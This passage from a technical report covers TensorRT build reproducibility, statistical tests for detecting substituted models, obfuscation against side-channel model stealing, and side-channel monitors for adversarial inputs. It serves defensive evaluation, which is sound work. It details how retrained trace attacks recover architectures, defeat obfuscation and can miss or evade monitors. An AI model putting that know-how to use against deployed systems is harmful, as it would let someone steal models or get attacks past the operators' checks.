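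Alves and colleagues name TensorRT among the libraries that can break reproducibility, and their scheme requires operators to disable automatic tuning. A similar scheme for TensorRT would therefore have to distribute one finished engine.

### GPU generations and batch sizes

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three language models on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, always choosing the highest-scoring token. Depending on the model and question set, 31% to 100% of the answers differed between at least two of the GPUs.

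The percentages are high because one changed token can alter everything after it. About 1% of the tokens were close enough to a tie for the difference between GPUs to matter. If each token has a 0.2% chance of changing, a 500-token answer has a 63% chance of changing somewhere (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰).

The answers also varied on a single GPU, where changing the mix of requests in a batch altered up to 25% of them. The number of requests changes the shape of the matrices, so the software may choose another kernel or divide a sum differently. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, found a case in which Nvidia's library cuBLAS split a sum of 576 products into three parts of 192, then added the three results.

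In Cankaya's tests, the batch size affected an answer, but the content of the other requests in the batch did not. Some neighbouring sizes, such as four and five, gave identical results. Batch size had no effect when the model was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens.

The effects of software updates are just as uneven. Moving from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100, but moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed internal values by 1 to 5%. Yang and colleagues add that a driver update can change the bits if the driver compiles the kernels when the program loads.

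Cooper and colleagues wrote replacement kernels that add numbers in an order determined only by the shape of the matrices. Layers using these kernels produced identical bits on all three GPUs. Across all the models and question sets, only one complete answer differed, because the attention kernels had not been replaced. Their experiments also show why choosing settings by timing makes exact matching harder. An automatic search picked the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes, and repeating it on one GPU gave different settings for one shape.

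However, different settings sometimes produce the same bits. Yang and colleagues wrote a checker that reads compiled kernels and groups those that must give identical results. They tried it on 51,152 configurations on a GB300 GPU, and every match it reported held when tested on the hardware. The checker works on kernels written in the programming language Triton, but a similar tool for TensorRT could show which changes of tactic do not affect the output bits.

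### What may carry over to TensorRT

The studies of DiFR, bit-exact verification, EigenAI and differences between GPU generations all used language-model servers, and none tested TensorRT engines. Rounding differences have the same causes in TensorRT, but the error rates may differ.

An image classifier gives one answer per image, so a changed label does not affect the next one. The share of language-model answers that differed between GPUs, 31 to 100%, is therefore a poor guide to how many labels would differ. Batch size may also be less of a problem, because a camera may process one image at a time, while a language-model server constantly changes its batches. Cankaya found that the content of neighbouring requests has no effect, but NVIDIA's warning that it can matter in TensorRT still applies.

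Exact matching is reasonable when both sides run the same engine file on the same type of GPU with the same inputs and batch size. If the supplier built its own engine, the verifier needs a statistical test with a baseline from several honest builds. Cankaya's CPU method would first need a description of how each TensorRT tactic rounds, which nobody has published.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an investigator sends 1,000 test images, or probes, to a device and compares the labels with those from a trusted reference engine. For illustration, assume that an honest rebuild changes 0.5% of the labels and a substituted model changes 3%. If the probes are independent, the number of changed labels has an expected value of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)):

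| | Expected changes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rebuild | 5 | 2.2 |
| Substituted model | 30 | 5.4 |

A sensible rule is to flag the device if at least 14 labels differ. This script calculates how often that happens for three true rates of change:

```
from scipy.stats import binom

probes, threshold = 1000, 14
for rate in (0.005, 0.02, 0.03):
    print(rate, binom.sf(threshold - 1, probes, rate))
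```

A genuine rebuild produces 14 or more changes about 0.07% of the time, and a substituted model produces fewer than 14 about 0.03% of the time. These error rates make the test look excellent, but they depend on the 0.5% figure being correct.

Now suppose the investigator measured the 0.5% on engines from one board, while the supplier built its engine on another type of GPU, where honest engines change 2% of the labels. The expected number of changes is then 20, and the rule flags 94% of honest devices. The investigator could raise the threshold to reduce the false alarms, but most substituted models would then pass:

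| True rate for honest engines | Threshold | Honest engines flagged | Substituted models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14 | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 14 | 13% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 14 | 94% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 36 | 0.07% | 85% |

When the rate for honest engines is 2%, the investigator needs more probes. With 10,000 probes, the expected counts are 200 for honest engines and 300 for the alternative, with standard deviations of 14 and 17. A threshold of 245 would keep both error rates at or below about 0.1%.

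Comparing engines from only one board can easily give a wrong baseline. In the tests by Shafi and colleagues, AlexNet engines from the same board always made the same predictions, but engines from different boards differed on 0.7% of predictions. An investigator who had tested only one board might have treated any change as suspicious. With 1,000 probes, that rule would flag a legitimate engine from the other board 99.9% of the time.

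Averages can mislead too, because rebuilds tend to produce one of a few sets of outputs. Suppose half of all honest builds match the reference exactly and the other half change 1% of the labels. The average is still 0.5%, but the threshold of 14 flags about 7% of honest builds, roughly 100 times as many as the simple calculation predicts. Setting the threshold from the honest build that differs most from the reference is safer.

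The baseline also has to use the same inputs as the test. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's prompt template inserted the current date. When a comparison ran past midnight, the date change alone altered up to 37.6% of the answers, which looked like a hardware effect. For an image classifier, a different resizing method could cause a similar mistake. Probes whose top two classes nearly tie make the test more sensitive, but rebuilding the same model also changes their labels more often, so a baseline measured on ordinary photographs would be too low.

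Even with a correct baseline, a flag is a reason to investigate, not proof of substitution. If one device in 1,000 runs a substituted model, about four in ten flagged devices will be running the original. A pass doesn't rule out substitution either, since light fine-tuning might change no more labels than rebuilding the original model does. Comparing the full scores could reveal a fine-tuned model, provided the investigator knows how much scores vary between builds of the original.

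## Testing defences and monitors on the compiled engine

Compilation disrupts some attacks by accident, and a few researchers have proposed using it as a defence. Others rearrange a network's layers to mislead anyone who records a trace, or record traces themselves to detect attacks. All of these methods depend on the network structure that actually runs, so results from PyTorch or another compiler may not hold for a TensorRT engine.

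### Does compilation protect a model?

The argument for compilation as a defence is that trace attacks need to recognise where one layer ends and the next begins. Optimisation fuses layers and replaces familiar kernels, which makes those boundaries harder to identify, so a compiled model should be harder to copy.

The first step of this argument holds for DeepSniffer but not for methods that identify a known network from the overall shape of its trace. The second step is only partly true, because most convolutions keep their own kernels after fusion.

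Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues (2023), in *Compilation as a Defense*, tested the conclusion on four models, using the compiler TVM and an A100. TVM's tuner, AutoTVM, generates many versions of the code for each operation, times them on the GPU and searches for faster ones. The researchers ran up to 500 of these trials, recorded traces and gave them to DeepSniffer. They scored its predictions from 0 (no similarity to the real architecture) to 1 (identical), and gave exact figures for two models:

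| Model | Score without tuning | Score after 500 trials | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.168 | 0.101 | 39.6% |
| YOLOv4 | 0.222 | 0.126 | 43.3% |

The attack already failed on the untuned models. These had also been compiled with TVM, so the experiment measures the effect of tuning rather than of compilation as a whole. DeepSniffer also failed on the language model RoBERTa, and the researchers attribute this to operations that DeepSniffer did not recognise.

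Trawicki and colleagues do not report retraining DeepSniffer on TVM traces. Mindgard, the security company where one of the researchers works, describes the attack's classifier as trained on standard implementations in its 2025 summary, *Compilation as defense*. The company suggests recompiling models periodically so that attackers have to keep retraining. Whether compilation protects a model therefore depends on how well the attack works after retraining.

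Li, He and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence on this in *NeurObfuscator*. They generated 6,000 random networks for small images and 6,000 for large ones, compiled them with TVM and trained new predictors on the traces. TVM normally fuses normalisations and ReLUs into other layers, so the predictors only had to identify convolutions, fully connected layers, pooling and softmax. The table gives the predictors' error rates on networks outside the training data. An error rate of 0 means the predicted layer sequence was perfect.

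| What the attacker can measure | Small images, GTX 1660 | Large images, RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel times | 0.077 to 0.126 | 0.178 to 0.303 |
| Kernel times and main-memory traffic | 0.023 to 0.100 | 0.027 to 0.044 |
| Kernel times, main-memory traffic and cache activity | 0 to 0.013 | 0 to 0.004 |

With all three kinds of measurement, the retrained predictors recovered the fused layers almost perfectly. Sun and colleagues' attack on TVM networks also shows that fusion does not stop an attacker who trains on fused traces. However, Li and colleagues used exact readings from a profiler, and the predictors without cache data struggled on well-known networks for large images, such as ResNet-18. Compilation may therefore give some protection against an observer who can measure only timing.

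Heavy tuning can also make retraining require a lot of compute. Trawicki and colleagues used 83 GPU-hours for all their models and trials. If the time was proportional to the number of trials, tuning one model with 500 trials took about 16 GPU-hours, and tuning 6,000 training networks to the same degree would take nearly 100,000. TensorRT mostly chooses among existing kernels and usually finishes a build in minutes, so an attacker could collect training traces from it much faster.

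Periodic recompilation only helps if the new build looks different. Li and colleagues tuned one convolution with 200, 400 and 800 trials and got the same code each time. But Shafi and colleagues got different kernels from repeated AutoTVM builds of whole networks, so the amount of variation may depend on the network and settings. A TensorRT rebuild may change only a few kernels, and an attacker can include several builds in the training data.

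Blurring the trace also does nothing to prevent decompilation, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe as a new risk that deep learning compilers create.

### Changing the layers on purpose

Structural obfuscation changes a network's operations without changing the function it computes. NeurObfuscator can make eight such changes. For example, it can split a convolution into smaller ones or insert a convolution that copies its input. It can also duplicate a channel and split the channel's weights in the next layer between the two copies, so that a weight of 0.6 becomes two weights of 0.3.

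A genetic algorithm searches for the best combination of changes within a time limit set by the developer. It starts with 16 random combinations and runs each one on the GPU. It scores them by how much they mislead a group of trained predictors and how close they come to the time limit. It then keeps the best half, mixes and alters them, and repeats this for about 20 rounds.

For ResNet-18, Li and colleagues report an error rate of 2.44 after obfuscation, or 44 edits to the predicted layer sequence, while running time increased by only 2%. In another test, they disguised the size of a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels. The attacker estimated 207 and 93, and the layer took 2% longer to run. But the obfuscation algorithm had chosen the changes that worked best against these particular predictors, which had not been trained on any obfuscated networks.

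*NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) tested a better-prepared attacker who has a copy of the obfuscation tool. The attacker obfuscates many networks and trains a translation model on pairs of obfuscated and original layer sequences. During the attack, a predictor similar to DeepSniffer infers the obfuscated layers from the trace, and the translation model converts them back into the original ones. The paper also proposed ReDLock, an obfuscation method that makes random changes and is harder to reverse.

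In *DNN-Alias*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023) later tried layer balancing, which makes a network's kernels look more alike. Their tool measures how much running time and memory traffic vary between kernels, then searches for changes that reduce the variation. In ResNet-20, it reduced the standard deviation of kernel running times by 32%, so the kernels still differed considerably.

The table gives average error rates and running times for four well-known small-image networks: VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32.

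| Defence | Error before NeuroUnlock | Error after NeuroUnlock | Running time compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.64 | 0.31 | 1.37 times |
| ReDLock | 0.74 | 0.64 | About 2 times |
| DNN-Alias | 1.8 | 0.9 or 1.1 | About 1.4 times |

On random networks, NeuroUnlock was even more effective against NeurObfuscator, cutting the error from 0.62 to 0.20. It cut the error against ReDLock only from 0.74 to 0.60, so ReDLock's random changes were harder to reverse, but they also slowed the networks down the most. NeurObfuscator's average slowdown was 37%, compared with 2% for ResNet-18, but the ResNet-18 figure came from another GPU and a stricter time limit.

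The DNN-Alias result is less convincing than it looks. Ahmadi and colleagues report that the obfuscated layer sequences differed from the originals by only 0.1 on the same scale, so an attacker who read the obfuscated layers perfectly would have an error of about 0.1 without reversing the obfuscation. The error of 1.8 is mainly evidence that the traces confused one predictor. The paper also gives the error after NeuroUnlock as both 0.9 and 1.1, and does not say whether NeuroUnlock was retrained on networks that DNN-Alias had changed. Across 700 random networks, error rates ranged from 0.3 to 3.5.

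Hiding the architecture did not reliably prevent adversarial attacks either. In the NeuroUnlock experiments, the attacker built a substitute for VGG-11 and used it to create images that VGG-11 would misclassify:

| Substitute model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original VGG-11 architecture | 98% |
| Public ResNet-34 | 88% |
| Architecture recovered by NeuroUnlock | 75% |
| Public Inception-v3 | 48% |
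| Public GoogLeNet | 14% |
| Obfuscated architecture | 0.3% |

An attacker who downloaded ResNet-34 would have done better than one who used NeuroUnlock. The 0.3% is also a poor measure of protection, because the substitute with the obfuscated architecture failed to train and stayed near 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing. A real attacker would notice this and try another model.

Simpler defences can be ineffective or slow. Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work in which random noise of 5 to 30% raised DeepSniffer's error only from 0.08 to 0.16. Oblivious RAM, which hides the pattern of memory accesses, can make a program about ten times slower.

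Sun, Lam and colleagues (2024) object in *Streamlining DNN obfuscation to defend against model stealing attacks* that existing obfuscation is slow to apply and requires expert changes to compilers such as TVM. TensorRT users cannot make such changes because NVIDIA does not publish the builder's source code. They can change only the network definition and the settings NVIDIA provides.

### Decoys that TensorRT can remove

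TVM and TensorRT have different fusion rules, so a decoy that works in one may disappear in the other. This script creates a small network with three decoys: a multiplication by 1, a second ReLU and a convolution that copies its input.

```
import torch
from torch import nn

class Decoys(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.conv = nn.Conv2d(64, 64, 3, padding=1)
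        self.copy = nn.Conv2d(64, 64, 1, bias=False)
        nn.init.dirac_(self.copy.weight)
        self.register_buffer("one", torch.ones(1, 64, 1, 1))

    def forward(self, x):
        x = torch.relu(self.conv(x) * self.one)
        x = torch.relu(x)
        return torch.relu(self.copy(x))

torch.onnx.export(Decoys().eval(), torch.randn(1, 64, 56, 56),
                  "decoys.onnx")
```

The definition contains six operations. As with the earlier pair of classifiers that compile to the same layers, TensorRT can remove the multiplication by 1 and merge the first two ReLUs. The export tool may have already removed the multiplication before TensorRT loaded the file. The engine probably has two layers, each a convolution with a ReLU, and the copying convolution is the only decoy left.

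The surviving decoy adds about 13 million multiplications to the original 116 million, or 11%, but it can increase running time by much more. Li and colleagues found that, in TVM, inserting a copying convolution slowed a layer by 39 to 89%.

The table applies TensorRT's published fusion rules to the other main kinds of change. The slowdowns are for single layers in TVM.

| Change | Slowdown in TVM | Likely result in TensorRT |
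|---|---|---|
| Divide the output channels between two convolutions | 21 to 27% | The builder may merge them again |
| Divide the input channels between two convolutions and add the results | Not given separately | Both convolutions remain, and one absorbs the addition |
| Add the output of a convolution whose weights are all zero | 70 to 130% | The convolution remains unless the builder detects the zeros |
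| Keep ReLU and normalisation separate | 14 to 15% | The developer has to block the fusion, for example by marking extra outputs |
| Add a tensor of zeros | About 4% for two additions | No separate layer remains, but memory traffic may increase |

Dividing the output channels is one of the lowest-overhead changes in TVM, but it produces two convolutions with the same input and filter size, which is the pattern of parallel layers that TensorRT merges. Dividing the input channels avoids this merging because the two convolutions read different data. Marking intermediate results as extra outputs exposes them to any application that runs the engine.

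Number formats can hide a decoy or cause it to change the network's outputs. If a developer widens an INT8 layer from 100 to 120 channels, TensorRT may pad both versions to 128, so the layer looks the same size as before. In TF32 mode, a convolution meant to copy its input would round 1.2345678 to 1.234375, so a network with decoys may not give exactly the same outputs as the original.

### Monitors that detect unusual inputs

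A monitor collects measurements while a network processes normal inputs, then raises an alarm when later measurements differ from these. The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no defences against adversarial attacks, but several research groups have built monitors for this purpose.

Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2023), in *EMShepherd*, placed an electromagnetic probe near a Xilinx board running a small clothing classifier. Their monitor needs only the emissions and the label that the classifier returns:

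1. It cuts each recording into segments, which correspond to layers or parts of layers, and keeps the frequencies around the chip's 150-megahertz clock.
2. A separate neural network for each segment estimates the class of the image from the emissions alone.
3. An anomaly detector compares the combined estimates with those for normal images that received the same label.

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a sandal so that the classifier labels it as trousers. The emissions still resemble those for a sandal, or at least differ from those for normal pictures of trousers, so the monitor raises an alarm.

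Ding and colleagues report an average detection rate of 94% at a false alarm rate of 10%. Their results for individual classes average 91% for one type of attack and 94% for the other. Detection was nearly perfect for most classes but fell to about 66% when the attacker's target was "shirt", which the original classifier often confused with similar clothes. On a larger network for colour photographs, the monitor detected close to 100% of adversarial images, with some false alarms.

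A false alarm rate of 10% is too high for most continuous uses. If 100 out of 100,000 images are adversarial, a monitor that detects 94% of them raises 94 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Ding and colleagues tested only one board and did not test an attacker who designs images to evade the monitor, though they argue that designing such images would be extremely hard.

Other monitors do not need a probe. *AdvHunter* (2024) uses hardware performance counters, which count processor events such as cache misses. It models normal readings as a combination of bell curves, called a Gaussian mixture model, and flags readings that have a low probability under that model. Like EMShepherd, it needs only the network's final label. *ClawGuard* (2026) extends emission-based monitoring to the hijacking of language-model agents.

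Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2021), in *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring*, used readings from `nvidia-smi`, Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, to detect adversarial attacks. They tested 14 attacks on 12 models and trained the detector on both normal and adversarial images. Its accuracy ranged from above 90% to below 60%, depending on the model, the attack and the images. They found that one reading every 30 milliseconds was often too infrequent. A ResNet-18 engine that takes 1.7 milliseconds per image would process about 17 images between readings, so a single adversarial image could easily go unnoticed.

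Counter-based monitors may also get less information from a TensorRT engine. An engine with fixed input sizes and no loops or branches runs the same kernels for every image, and most kernels do the same number of operations whatever the values are, so instruction counts and memory traffic would hardly change. Power and emissions are more promising because they still depend on the values. Before training a detector, a developer should test whether the chosen measurement differs between normal inputs.

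### Why updates cause false alarms

A monitor can wrongly flag a new engine as an attack. In tests by Shafi and colleagues, three ResNet-18 engines built from the same model took an average of 3.93, 5.34 and 6.21 milliseconds, and the times for a single engine had a standard deviation of 0.87 milliseconds. Averaging 100 independent runs would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.09. If a monitor used such averages and was trained only on the first engine, the other two would be about 16 and 26 standard deviations above its normal average.

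A monitor like EMShepherd could also fail if a rebuild changes the number of segments in a recording, which depends on both the network and its implementation. Each segment has its own classifier, so if the rebuild fuses two layers that used to be separate, the later segments may reach the wrong classifiers.

Different changes call for different amounts of new training, a process called re-enrolment:

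| Change | What may look different | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same engine on another board of the same type | Signal strength, temperature and noise | Check the false alarm rate and adjust the threshold |
| Driver update | Clock behaviour, gaps between kernels and any code the driver compiles | Repeat the normal recordings and retrain if they have shifted |
| Rebuild with the same software | Kernels and their times | Retrain, preferably on several builds |
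| New INT8 scales | Values and emissions, and sometimes fusions | Retrain |
| New GPU type or TensorRT version | Almost everything | Choose the measurements again and retrain |

Zoppi and Ceccarelli also recommend choosing the measurements again for each new system. GPU memory use helped reveal attacks in an earlier study by other researchers, but it stayed constant in Zoppi and Ceccarelli's experiments.

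Re-enrolment requires a trusted engine, because a monitor trained on a compromised one will classify the attack as normal. The operator should first verify the engine's hash and test its outputs, then record normal inputs under the temperatures, clock speeds and workloads expected in use. Ding and colleagues used 60% of their images for training and 20% for setting the threshold, which would be 42,000 and 14,000 recordings if they recorded all 70,000 clothing images.

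The final check needs recordings the monitor has not used before. If 3,000 independent normal recordings produce no alarms, the true false alarm rate is probably below 0.1% (at 95% confidence). At a rate of 0.1%, a device that processes ten images a second could raise up to 864 false alarms a day. Copying one engine file to all identical devices avoids much of this work, because the monitor then has to handle only the differences between boards.

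### A procedure for testing a defence

The following procedure applies to structural obfuscation and, with a few changes, to monitors.

1. Record the build as described for repeatable builds. Keep the original model and make an unprotected engine from it with the same settings. The comparison must be between two engines, because comparing a protected engine with a PyTorch model would credit the defence with the effects of ordinary compilation.

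2. Apply the defence to the network definition before compilation. If the engine uses INT8, add the decoys before choosing the scales and Q/DQ nodes, so that the decoys get suitable scales too.

3. Export the layer lists from both engines and count the types of layer. Differences in kernels or data conversions can also change the list, so it is worth finding each decoy by name.

```
import json
from collections import Counter

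def count(path):
    layers = json.load(open(path))["Layers"]
    return Counter(layer.get("LayerType") for layer in layers)

plain, protected = count("plain.json"), count("protected.json")
print("added:", protected - plain)
print("removed:", plain - protected)
```

If these counts did not change, the builder may have removed every decoy. Comparing the shapes and tactics would reveal changes to a layer's size or tactic, which do not appear in the counts. A profiler trace of each engine will then show whether the surviving changes affect the kernels.

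4. Measure how much an adaptive attacker can recover. This attacker knows the defence, has the tool that applies it and trains on protected engines. Build at least five engines of each network and reserve at least one for the final test. If the attacker's aim is to reconstruct unknown networks, reserve some complete architectures too. Three training sets help to separate the effects:

| Attacker's training data | What the test shows |
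|---|---|
| PyTorch traces | Whether an existing attack works without changes |
| Traces from unprotected engines | Whether the defence fools an attacker who doesn't expect it |
| Traces from protected engines, labelled with the original layers | How much protection remains once the attacker knows the defence |

The last result should decide whether the defence is worth using. Tests should report the worst build as well as the average, because an attacker may get a device with a poorly protected engine. They should also include identifying the network from a list, because a fixed set of decoys may make its trace unusually recognisable, and layer error rates would not show this. Anyone who buys one copy of the product could record its trace and use it to identify other copies.

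5. Measure accuracy by running the full acceptance tests on the protected engine, not just on the source model, as the backdoors of Chen and colleagues make necessary. Compare its labels and scores with those from several builds of the unprotected model.

6. Measure running time over several builds at the device's normal clock and power settings. If build times vary by 10%, it takes about 200 builds of each version to reduce the uncertainty in the difference to 1%, which is barely enough to detect a 2% slowdown. Reusing kernel choices for the unchanged layers can reduce the number of builds. Include the slowest runs as well as the average, because a camera or robot may have a strict deadline for each image.

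For a monitor, step 2 becomes enrolment on several trusted builds, and step 3 becomes a check that the measurements vary between inputs. Step 4 uses adversarial inputs that fool the compiled engine, including some designed to look normal to the monitor. The false alarm test should use normal inputs on a build not used for enrolment. The running time should include the monitor's delay, which was 169 milliseconds after each image in EMShepherd. A monitor that slow can record an attack on a fast-moving robot but may be too late to stop the robot from acting on it.
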